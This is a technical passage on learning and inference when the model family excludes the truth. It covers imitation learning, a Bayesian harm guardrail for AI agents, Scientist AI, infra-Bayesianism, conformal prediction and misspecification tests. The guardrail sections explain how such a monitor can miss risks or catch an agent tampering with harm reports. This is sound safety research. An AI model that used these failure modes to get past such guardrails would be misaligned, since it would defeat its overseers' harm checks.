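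In the example, the true policy was one of the models. Suppose instead that the demonstrator picks a starred restaurant for one client 99% of the time, and that one of her early choices has no star. That choice rules out the model that gives starred restaurants a probability of 1, and the posterior settles on 2/3, the nearest remaining value. Once the other models have left the kept set, the imitator stops asking about this client. It then recommends restaurants without a star a third of the time, compared with 1% for the demonstrator.

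Cohen and colleagues name the assumption of realizability as one of their method's main weaknesses. They consider realizability infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They think it plausible that the imitator would rarely cause a bad event if the best approximation in its family rarely does, but they leave approximate realizability to future work. Their conjecture would not help the client who wants starred restaurants, because the best approximation by KL divergence makes the unwanted choice a third of the time.

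### A guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to the design of a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is too high. Each hypothesis, which the paper calls a theory, predicts the data and gives a probability of harm for each action.

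Averaging over the theories can hide a serious risk. Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.1%, 2% and 50%, respectively. The average is about 0.8%, but if the third theory is true, the real risk is 50%. The guardrail therefore selects theories by the same rule as the imitator and takes the highest harm probability among them. If α is 1% or below, it keeps the third theory and outputs 50%.

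The theorem states that if α < δw, where w is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm. This holds even if the data depend on one another and on the agent's actions.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w, where w is the theory's prior weight. When the data come from the true theory, this quantity never increases on average from one step to the next. Ville's inequality, a 1939 result about such processes, then implies that the probability of it ever growing by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight stays at or above δw. The true theory then remains in the kept set, and the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one. The proof requires w to be positive, since otherwise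 1/w is infinite.

For independent data, Bengio and colleagues proved that the guardrail can eventually use a single theory, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. After enough data, no rival has a larger posterior weight than the truth, so a rival with a lower harm probability than the truth can't have the largest product. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data required.

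Even when the assumption holds, a small prior weight makes the guardrail very cautious. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ is 1%, α must be below 8 × 10⁻³³, so a theory with almost no support can block an action. Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and sees only the reward of the one it takes. The problem had ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near zero but few when α was near 1, where explosions were frequent. At large values of α, it also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The true theory was among the 1,024 in every episode, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

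Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on the true theory having positive prior weight. They give a counterexample, like the earlier one with two equally wrong coins, in which the posterior never converges. For independent data, they note that the convergence result can use the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence instead of the true theory. The harm bound can still fail, because a theory can be close to the truth about the data and wrong about harm. If none of the theories includes a dangerous interaction between two medicines, the risk of the combination might be below 1% under all of them when it is really 20%. A system that relied on the most cautious theory would then approve the prescription.

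The truth may also be in the family without the data ever favouring it. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the variable "harm" records actual harm with one in which it records only reported harm. While reporting is accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights don't change. If reporting fails, the data favour the reported-harm theory. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories until reporting fails, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the reports, provided that tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

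### Later papers on Scientist AI

The guardrail became part of a larger programme called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed an AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a non-technical overview. The most detailed version is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), where the predictor approximates a posterior over causal models written in natural language, mathematics and computer code.

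At least one of the causal models must still be correct, and each must have a positive prior weight. The 2026 paper defends the first requirement on the grounds that the language is general, allowing programs of any length. It cites the Church–Turing thesis, that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and concludes that the language can express every known scientific model.

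This defence makes a positive prior weight more plausible, but the bounds also depend on the weight's size, which shrinks exponentially with program length. If the shortest correct program is a megabyte long, or 8 million bits, the mixture bound is about 5.5 million nats, and the 2024 guardrail would need an α below 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Amodei and colleagues raised this difficulty with long descriptions and finite data.

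The main safety theorem of 2026 differs from the harm bound of 2024. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use behind a guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a threshold. Before training, some share of the predictors at each level of training loss is dangerous. The bound is the largest of these shares multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase it. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the ideal posterior, not the true distribution. They acknowledge that this posterior can be wrong if the family is mis-specified, and they leave open whether it captures the relevant hazards. LawZero, the organisation behind the programme, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

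### Agents that are part of their world

A predictor whose answers affect the world may have no correct answer. Suppose an app announces the probability of a traffic jam. If it announces less than 50%, people drive and the probability is 90%. If it announces 50% or more, they stay at home and the probability is 10%. So no announcement is correct. In the 2026 design, the predictor can still be right about what would follow each announcement, because it treats the announcement as an intervention. Separate software looks for a prediction that remains correct once released, and if none exists, it can release one with a small mismatch.

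The truth is also hard to include among the hypotheses when other agents are learning too. Suppose two players repeatedly play a game, and each models the other as a coin with an unknown bias. Both change their behaviour in response to what they have seen, so neither behaves like a coin, and both model families are mis-specified. One player could add models of opponents who treat her as a coin and adapt to what they see. But she would then be reasoning about such opponents, and the other player's family includes no one who does that. If he added such a player, her family would no longer include him, and so on without end.

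The grain-of-truth problem is to find beliefs that give positive probability to every other player's best strategy when those players choose their strategies by the same kind of reasoning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) traces the problem to work from 1993 and notes that there are many impossibility results related to it.

Players cannot solve it simply by simulating each other. If program A simulates program B while B simulates A, neither may ever finish. A program that could predict its own output could also output the opposite of its prediction. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids both difficulties with an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that queries the oracle about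 whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used such oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their family contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. They proved that such a program can also compute the best policy for a Bayesian agent that uses the whole family as its hypotheses. The family therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power, and the mixture bound applies in those environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents the same solution at greater length.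 The 2025 paper extends it from binary symbols to larger alphabets and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

These results show that an agent can in principle include the truth about a world of agents like itself among its hypotheses, but they don't give a practical way to do so. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually stops changing, with no general way to tell when it has stopped. The mixture bound also covers only what the agent observes, so the agent can remain wrong about actions it never tries.

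### Sets of distributions instead of single ones

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the truth has to be in one of the sets. The simplest version uses credal sets, which are closed and convex. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case:

maximise over actions a the minimum over distributions P in the set of E_P[reward of a].

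*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates the rule with a bet that pays 100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If an agent following the rule knows only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.6, it will accept the bet at any price up to 30.

A small example shows how a set can help when every single distribution is wrong. Suppose bits arrive in pairs. The second bit is always 0. The first is a 1 about 90% of the time, but the process behind it is too complicated for the learner to model. An ordinary Bayesian has two hypotheses:

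| | First bit is 1 | Second bit is 0 | Average loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 0.69 nats |
| B | 90% | 90% | 0.43 nats |

After 100 pairs, the posterior odds in favour of B are typically more than 10¹¹ to 1. Someone then offers the learner a repeated bet that wins 1 if the second bit is 0 and loses 20 if it is 1. Under B, the expected gain is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so she always declines, although she would never lose. She has rejected the hypothesis that was right about the second bit because B fits the pairs better overall.

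An infra-Bayesian can use the set of all distributions in which the second bit is always 0. This set contains the true distribution, whatever produces the first bits. The bet gains 1 under every distribution in it, so the worst-case rule accepts the bet.

Conditioning each member of a set of probability distributions separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet pays 1 if the ball is yellow, and also if it is red or black, whichever the player chooses. Choosing black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while choosing red guarantees only 1/3. If she then learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditions each distribution separately, the chance of red is at least 1/3 but the chance of black could be zero, so she switches to red.

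Infra-Bayesianism prevents this switch by storing an extra number with each distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies this offset as the difference between the theory and a direct use of credal sets. If the chance of yellow was p, the offset is also p, the expected payment from the outcome that did not occur. The player leaves the other probabilities unscaled, at 1/3 for red and 2/3 − p for black. Red is then worth 1/3 + p, which could be as low as 1/3. Black is worth (2/3 − p) + p = 2/3 under every distribution, so she keeps to her plan.

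An agent with several sets must learn which one to rely on. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a family of hypotheses that each recommend one action in every state. Each hypothesis predicts only that, if the agent takes the recommended action, the reward plus a score for the next state will average at least a certain amount. It makes no prediction about the other actions.

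*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares the learner with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, and notes that this is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight. In the example with pairs of bits, a learner that could also bet on the first bit might earn more by always choosing 1. The guarantee doesn't require it to do so, because the set allows any first bits.

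The choice of sets also brings back the problem of specification, because a set that is too narrow may exclude the truth. The set of all distributions certainly contains the truth, but it guarantees nothing about the second bit. If the analyst allows the second bit to be 1 up to 1% of the time, the guaranteed expected gain from the bet falls from 1 to 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. If the agent stood to lose 100 instead of 20, it would refuse the bet.

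A Bayesian could object that the learner only needed a third hypothesis, with 90% for the first bit and 100% for the second. That would be enough here, because this hypothesis correctly predicts the bit she is betting on. But in a larger world, she would need an adequate model of everything that affects the fit, including parts that don't matter to her decision. A set of distributions lets her leave those parts unspecified, but then she can't benefit from knowing that some members of the set are much more likely than others.

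## Methods that assume only part of the model is right

Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified. Statisticians and econometricians have long done something similar by assuming only what a particular calculation needs. Their methods can give correct answers even when the analyst doesn't know how to write down a family of distributions that contains the true one. Each method still depends on some assumption, and its answer can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

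### A linear mean with unspecified noise

Suppose that

y = ⟨w, x⟩ + v, with E[v | x] = 0,

where ⟨w, x⟩ is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The noise v averages zero at every input, and the analyst assumes nothing else about it. It may be skewed, and its spread may vary from one input to another. The model gives no probability for any dataset, so she has no likelihood to maximise.

The assumption still determines w. Averaging over the noise at a fixed input, and then over the inputs, gives E[x_j v] = E[x_j E[v | x]] = 0 for each input variable x_j. Since v is y − ⟨w, x⟩, it follows that

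E[x_j (y − ⟨w, x⟩)] = 0 for j = 1, …, d.

These d equations in d unknowns are called moment equations. If no input variable is a linear combination of the others, the equations have only one solution, w = E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xy]. Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives the ordinary least squares estimate.

A line that gives the true average output minimises expected squared error at every input, so the same w remains optimal under covariate shift. This would hold even if the shape of the noise changed between source and target, which covariate shift does not allow, as long as its mean stayed at zero.

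Knowing less about the noise makes the estimates somewhat less precise. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, least squares needs about twice as much data as maximum likelihood with the correct noise model for the same precision. The coefficients can also be used to predict only the average outcome, not the probability that a particular house will sell for less than its mortgage.

The method fails when the mean is not linear. For y = x² on [0, 1], with a constant term, the moment equations give the earlier line y = x − 1/6. The residual, x² − x + 1/6, averages zero over the interval and is uncorrelated with x, so both equations hold. But the residual is 1/6 at both ends and −1/12 in the middle, so its mean is not zero at every input, and the fitted line changes with the range of inputs.

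If the noise averaged zero at every input, the equation would also hold with x² in place of x_j. For this line, the left side is 1/180 instead of zero, and no line satisfies all three equations. The generalised method of moments uses extra equations like this one, which can make the estimate more precise and can also reveal that the model of the mean is wrong.

Instrumental variables apply the same idea when an unrecorded cause affects both x and y. Suppose an ice-cream seller's price is x = z + u, where z is the wholesale cost and u is the heat, both measured from their averages. Sales are y = −2x + 3u, and z and u are independent with variance 1. Heat raises both price and sales, so least squares gives a slope of −0.5 instead of −2. An analyst who knows the wholesale cost can use E[z(y − wx)] = 0, which gives w = E[zy]/E[zx] = −2. She has to assume that the cost is unrelated to the heat,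 and with only one instrument she cannot check this from the data.

### Accuracy from agreement rates

A developer may want to know how often a trained model is wrong on unlabelled target data, but this is impossible without assumptions. Suppose a binary classifier has an error rate of 10% on some inputs. If every true label were reversed, its error rate would be 90%, but the unlabelled data would be identical. Any estimate from those data would therefore be off by at least 40 percentage points in one of the two cases.

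An assumption about the errors can be enough. Suppose three classifiers each choose between two labels, their errors are independent given the true label, and each is equally accurate on both labels. If classifier i has accuracy a_i, classifiers i and j agree with probability a_i a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j). Writing c_i for 2a_i − 1, this becomes

2 × (agreement rate of i and j) − 1 = c_i c_j.

Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first classifier's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second classifier and 70% for the third.

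The equations have a second solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which comes from reversing all the labels. The developer has to rule it out by assuming that the classifiers are better than chance. Two classifiers would not be enough to determine the accuracies, because an agreement rate of 74% fits both 90% and 80% and, equally well, 100% and 74%.

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended this approach to losses such as log-loss, and credited the econometric work on moment equations as an inspiration. Their three-view assumption says that the input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent given the label. It also requires the loss to have the form

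A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y),

where f_v is the model's score for label y based on view v. A network that scores each view separately and adds the scores before computing probabilities satisfies the second condition.

The developer can calculate the average of A from unlabelled data. The remaining unknowns are the share π_j of each label j and the average score M_v(i, j) that view v gives to label i when the true label is j. Independence implies that, for any labels a, b and c,

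E[f₁(x₁, a) f₂(x₂, b) f₃(x₃, c)] = Σ_j π_j M₁(a, j) M₂(b, j) M₃(c, j).

Similar equations hold for single scores and pairs of scores. The developer estimates the left sides from unlabelled data and solves for the unknowns, up to a reordering of the labels. She then picks the ordering with the lowest loss. This ordering is correct if the model's scores match the true labels on average.

The number of examples required depends on the number of labels and the frequency of the rarest one, but not on the number of parameters in the model. It grows without limit as the scores separate the labels less well. The theorem holds for any difference between source and target, even if the model family does not contain the truth.

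Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits altered to satisfy the independence assumption. They combined three random images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, and then changed the brightness across the image to create a shift. With 10,000 unlabelled test images, the method estimated the loss accurately across the range of shifts. Because the images were designed to satisfy this assumption, the experiment does not show how the method performs on ordinary images.

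They call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. It fails, for example, if people write the digit 4 in two ways, because one view then gives information about the others even when the label is known. They address this by requiring independence only within each way of writing the digit, but the two ways must then produce distinguishable scores.

Shared errors can make the estimate misleading. Suppose the three classifiers above give the same wrong answer on 10% of the target inputs, perhaps because those images are blurred, and behave as before on the rest. The first classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. But the agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90.4%, with no sign that it is wrong.

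### How well current estimators work

Most estimators for neural networks use rougher signals than the three-view method. One learns a confidence threshold and takes the share of target inputs above it as the predicted accuracy. Another compares the predictions of different models, assuming that models that disagree more often are wrong more often.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective if this exceeded 0.7. A correlation of 1 means that the method ranks the models correctly, and 0 means that its ranking is no better than a random one.

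| Test data | Type of shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Image background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| DomainNet | Artistic style | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Different hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Rare group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
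| CheXpert | Rare group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The agreement method was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. There were only eight datasets on which at least half of the methods were effective. The methods did well on several collections of synthetically corrupted images, which earlier studies had used most often, so those studies probably made the methods look more effective than they are.

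The worst results came from rare groups. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most blond people in the training photographs are women. Networks learn this correlation, so they can confidently misclassify blond men, who make up the target data. When Yu and colleagues formed groups by category in another dataset, without such a misleading correlation, the average rank correlation of five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79.

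The theory behind the agreement method assumes that the models are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. Calibration was much worse on RxRx1, a set of microscope images, than on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings, but the rank correlation was higher on RxRx1 (0.98 against 0.93). The method can therefore work when this assumption fails, but a developer then has no guarantee that it will work on the next dataset.

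Even a perfect ranking of models doesn't give their error rates. A method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 30 percentage points still has a rank correlation of 1. It would help a developer choose between models but not decide whether the best one is safe to use.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of one prediction, and controls how often the set contains the true outcome. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction:

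1. Fit any model f to one part of the data and keep n other examples for calibration.
2. On each calibration example, compute the error |y − f(x)|, called its score.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the intended coverage.
4. For a new input x, report the interval f(x) ± q.

With 99 calibration examples and an intended coverage of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. With fewer than nine examples, the required position is past the end of the list, so the interval is infinite.

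The interval contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, however badly the model fits. The proof requires only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. With 99 calibration examples, exchangeability makes the new example's score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%.

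For the line y = x − 1/6, fitted to y = x² on [0, 1], q is about 0.119 with many calibration examples. The interval covers 90% of new outcomes from the same range, even though the model family is wrong. It misses every outcome where x is within 0.05 of either end and covers all the others. On [1, 2], where the guarantee doesn't apply, it covers none of the outcomes.

### Conformal prediction under covariate shift

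According to *KMM-CP* (2026), exchangeability is "rarely realistic in practice". Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, replaced it with the weaker assumption that only the distribution of inputs changes. Their method applies importance weighting to the calibration scores, leaving the fitted model as it is. Each score receives a share of the total weight equal to

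w(x_i) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

where w is the density ratio of target to source and x is the new input. The new input's own share goes to an infinite score, because its true score is unknown. The value of q is then the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. If w is known exactly, the interval again has coverage of at least 1 − α on the target.

Suppose a model's errors in predicting house prices are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000 for new houses and between $0 and $50,000 for old ones. Old houses make up 10% of the source data and 50% of the target data.

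| Method | q for new houses | q for old houses | Coverage on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | $9,800 | $9,800 | 59% |
| Weighted | $40,000 | $40,000 | 90% |
| Separate calibration by age | $9,000 | $45,000 | 90% |

The weighted interval is four times as wide because the target has more of the houses that the model predicts badly. A shift towards easier inputs would make the interval narrower, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out.

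Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, averaging over 5,000 random splits with an intended coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of outcomes without shift and 82.2% with it. Using the known weights raised coverage under shift to 90.8%.

They also estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from the target, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). Coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees. Logistic regression was well-specified here because the researchers had created a shift of exactly the form it assumes. The intervals from random forests varied more in length, and some were much longer.

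Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of calibration examples, commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw². In the house-price example, 1,000 calibration houses count as about 360. In extreme cases, the new input's own share of the total weight exceeds α, and the interval is infinite. An infinite interval is useless for predicting the price, but it shows the user that the calibration data contain too few similar houses.

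### What the coverage guarantee leaves open

The guarantee holds on average over inputs. In the house-price example, the weighted interval covers every new house but only 80% of old ones. A user who cares about a particular house might want 90% coverage at every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs are continuous, any method that guarantees this for every distribution must give intervals of infinite expected length.

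Their proof adds a rare exception to an ordinary distribution. With a tiny probability ε, each example has a particular input x and an arbitrary outcome y. A method with guaranteed coverage at every input must include y in its interval at x with probability at least 1 − α. But n training examples contain the exception with probability at most nε, so training data from the two distributions can hardly ever be told apart. The method must therefore include y almost as often when there is no exception. Since y could be any number, the interval must usually be infinite, even for data from a smooth and simple distribution.

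The analyst can achieve a weaker goal by dividing the inputs into groups in advance and calibrating each group separately. The guarantee then holds for each group. In the last row of the house-price table, this makes the intervals narrower for new houses and wider for old houses. Each group needs at least nine calibration examples for a finite interval at 90% coverage.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration samples. Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that, with a large sample and no shift, about half of all calibration samples give intervals with less than the intended coverage. A developer who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage with 1,000 calibration examples should aim for about 93.9%.

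Under covariate shift, this margin must be larger. Pournaderi considers a group that makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target, with a density ratio of 21. An earlier type of bound uses the largest ratio, which makes the calibration set effectively 21 times smaller. His bound uses the average ratio over the part of the target where the ratio is highest. For an intended coverage of 95%, this part is 5% of the target and the average is 5.2, so the calibration set is effectively about five times smaller.

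Errors in the estimated weights lower the guaranteed coverage further. Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that the loss of coverage is at most half the average absolute error in the weights, so an average error of 0.1 lowers coverage by at most five percentage points. The analyst usually cannot calculate this error because she does not know the true ratio. None of these bounds applies if the relation between inputs and outputs has changed.

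### Training for the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation changes how the model is trained. The analyst chooses a set U of distributions that the target might follow and then solves

minimise over θ the maximum over Q in U of E_Q[loss of θ].

If the target is in U, the model's expected loss on it is no larger than this worst-case value, even if the model family does not contain the truth. As with the sets of distributions in infra-Bayesian theory, the guarantee depends on the analyst choosing a set large enough to contain the target.

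Yu and colleagues describe a version in which U is a ball around the training distribution, containing every distribution within a chosen distance of it. If the distance is the KL divergence, the distributions in the ball give different weights to the same examples. Other distances also allow small changes to the examples themselves, such as a few altered pixels. If the analyst knows which groups matter, such as patients from different hospitals, she can instead let U contain every mixture of those groups. The worst case is then the group with the highest average loss.

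Suppose we fit straight lines to y = x², and the source inputs fall into two groups, with 90% in [0, 1] and 10% in [1, 2].

| Training | Fitted line | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [1, 2] | Average error on source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.62x − 0.44 | 0.039 | 0.285 | 0.063 |
| Worst group | 2x − 0.67 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Training for the worst group cuts the largest error by more than two thirds but raises the average error on the source by about 40%. There would be no trade-off if the family also included an x² term, because both methods would then find the true curve.

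A set that is too large can make the model almost useless. Suppose an outcome is "yes" 95% of the time, and the model predicts one probability for every case. Ordinary training on log-loss gives 95%, with an average loss of 0.20 nats. If U allows each outcome to become up to twice as common, the share of "no" could rise to 10%, so the robust prediction is 90%. If U allows a tenfold increase, "no" could become as common as "yes". The robust prediction is then 50%, with a loss of 0.69 nats, and the training data no longer affect it.

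The analyst cannot learn from the source data how far the target will move, so she has to choose the size of the set from other knowledge. This is harder than choosing the learning rate of a tempered posterior, which she can at least test on source data. Yu and colleagues say that the ball version suffers from "over-pessimism". They also report that no current method for improving performance under shift, including this one, has significantly outperformed ordinary training in experiments.

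### What each method still assumes

| Method | What it provides | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares from moment equations | Coefficients that stay correct when the inputs shift | The mean is linear, and the noise averages zero at every input |
| Instrumental variables | The effect of x on y despite an unrecorded cause | The effect is linear, and the instrument influences x but is unrelated to the noise |
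| Three-view risk estimation | The average loss on unlabelled target data | The views are independent given the label, and the scores distinguish the labels and match them on average |
| Confidence and agreement estimators | A ranking of models by target accuracy | Confidence or agreement still tracks accuracy on the target |
| Split conformal prediction | Average coverage for any model | Calibration and new examples are exchangeable |
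| Weighted conformal prediction | Average coverage on the target | Only the input distribution changes, its density ratio is known, and the source covers the target inputs |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | A limit on the expected target loss | The target is in the chosen set, and there are enough data to estimate the worst case |

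## Testing whether a model is mis-specified

Methods that make fewer assumptions often give wider intervals or less precise estimates, so an analyst wants to know whether she needs them. She can test her model family against data. A failed test is evidence that the family is wrong, but passing is weaker evidence that it is right, because she may have too little data or may have checked the wrong feature.

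### What held-out loss shows

The average log-loss of a model q on new data estimates

H(p) + D(p ‖ q),

where H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution. Two models tested on the same data share the first term, so the difference between their losses estimates the difference between their KL divergences. With enough data, held-out loss therefore ranks models correctly. If model A has a loss of 2.00 nats and model B has 1.95, B is 0.05 nats closer to the truth. A must be at least 0.05 nats from the truth, because a divergence cannot be negative. For discrete data the entropy cannot be negative either, so B's divergence is at most 1.95 nats, but it could still be 0.01 or 1.

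Some fields have a better reference distribution to test against. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) points out that physicists often train a network to imitate a slower simulator built on known laws, so they have samples from a meaningful true distribution. Nobody has a comparable theory of text. Even in physics, comparing the network's samples with the simulator's often reveals faults. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) reports that many generative models for particle physics are not yet accurate beyond the first few moments (quantities such as the mean and variance).

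### The information matrix test

Halbert White's 1982 test compares the two forms of Fisher information, A and B, which are equal if the family is well-specified. The analyst estimates both at the fitted parameters, puts the differences between their entries in a vector d, and computes n·dᵀC⁻¹d, where C is the estimated covariance of √n·d. She rejects the family if the result is larger than chance would explain.

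What the test detects depends on the family. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, the entries for the mean always agree, and those for the variance have the ratio

B/A = (κ − 1)/2,

where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised data. The ratio is 1 for Gaussian data, 2.5 for Laplace data and 0.02 for the earlier sample with two clusters. The remaining entry measures skewness. A distribution with the skewness and kurtosis of a Gaussian would therefore pass at any sample size, whatever its shape. For the family of independent coins, A and B are both 1/(p(1 − p)) whatever the sequence, so the test can never reject that family for the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …

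A test that compares every entry of the two matrices loses power when the model has many parameters. *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) reduces the comparison to one or two numbers. Its first test checks whether the eigenvalues of B⁻¹A average 1. This can happen even when A and B differ, for example if the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.5. The second test also checks the average of the reciprocals, which is 1.33 in this example. Both averages equal 1 only if A = B.

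They applied the tests to a model that infers which skills a pupil has from exam answers. They fitted the model, with five latent skills, to 536 pupils' answers to 15 problems on subtracting fractions, and used it to simulate classes of 134 pupils. Then they fitted models that lacked some of the skills. When two important skills were missing, both tests separated wrong models from right ones with an AUC above 0.99. When a different but overlapping set of three skills was missing, the AUC was 0.82 for the first test and 0.77 for the second. When the missing skill mattered for only two problems, the AUC was about 0.6, little better than guessing. That omission barely changes the distribution of answers, but it would matter to a teacher who wanted to know about that skill.

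The theory requires A and B to be positive definite. A network with more parameters than training examples usually has directions in which the loss is flat, which violates this condition. With a billion parameters, each matrix would also have 10¹⁸ entries.

### Predictive checks

In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws a parameter from the posterior, simulates a dataset as large as the real one, and computes a chosen statistic on it. She repeats this many times. If the real dataset's value lies far outside the simulated range, the model is wrong about the feature of the data that the statistic measures.

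For 100 alternating symbols, the number of runs shows that the coin family is mis-specified, because the real value is about ten standard deviations above the simulated average. The number of ones would not show this, because the fit already matches it. Similarly, a Gaussian fitted to the two clusters has the right mean and variance, but about 38 of every 100 simulated points fall within 0.5 of zero, where there are almost no real points.

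A developer can run the same check on a large generative model by comparing its samples with real data. The samples usually come from one fitted set of weights instead of from weights drawn from a posterior. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) counts linguistic features in human and generated texts and measures the distance between the two sets of counts.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses the model's own log-loss as the test statistic. If a language model matched the true distribution, its average loss on text it generates (its entropy) would equal its average loss on human text. This check does not require knowing the entropy of human text. The test covered 19 models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of three datasets and samples of up to 1,024 tokens. The models' entropy was much higher than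 their loss on human text, and the gap grew as the generated text became longer.

Scale helped little with ordinary text. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap shrank roughly as the −0.05 power of model size, so a model ten times as large had a gap only about 11% smaller. For computer code the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size roughly halved the gap. In a simplified theory, Cao and colleagues attributed this to rare tokens. After generating a token that appeared only once in its training data, a model may continue badly, and ordinary text contains more such tokens than code. That would be estimation error, so the check shows that these fitted models are wrong but doesn't show that their model families are mis-specified. A large gap also doesn't imply a large KL divergence per token. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives a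 worst-case bound in which a small divergence per token still allows a large gap over a long text.

A model can also pass this check and be badly wrong. The fair coin fitted to the alternating sequence has an entropy and a loss of 0.693 nats, and the Gaussian fitted to two clusters has 1.42 nats for both.

### A classifier as the test

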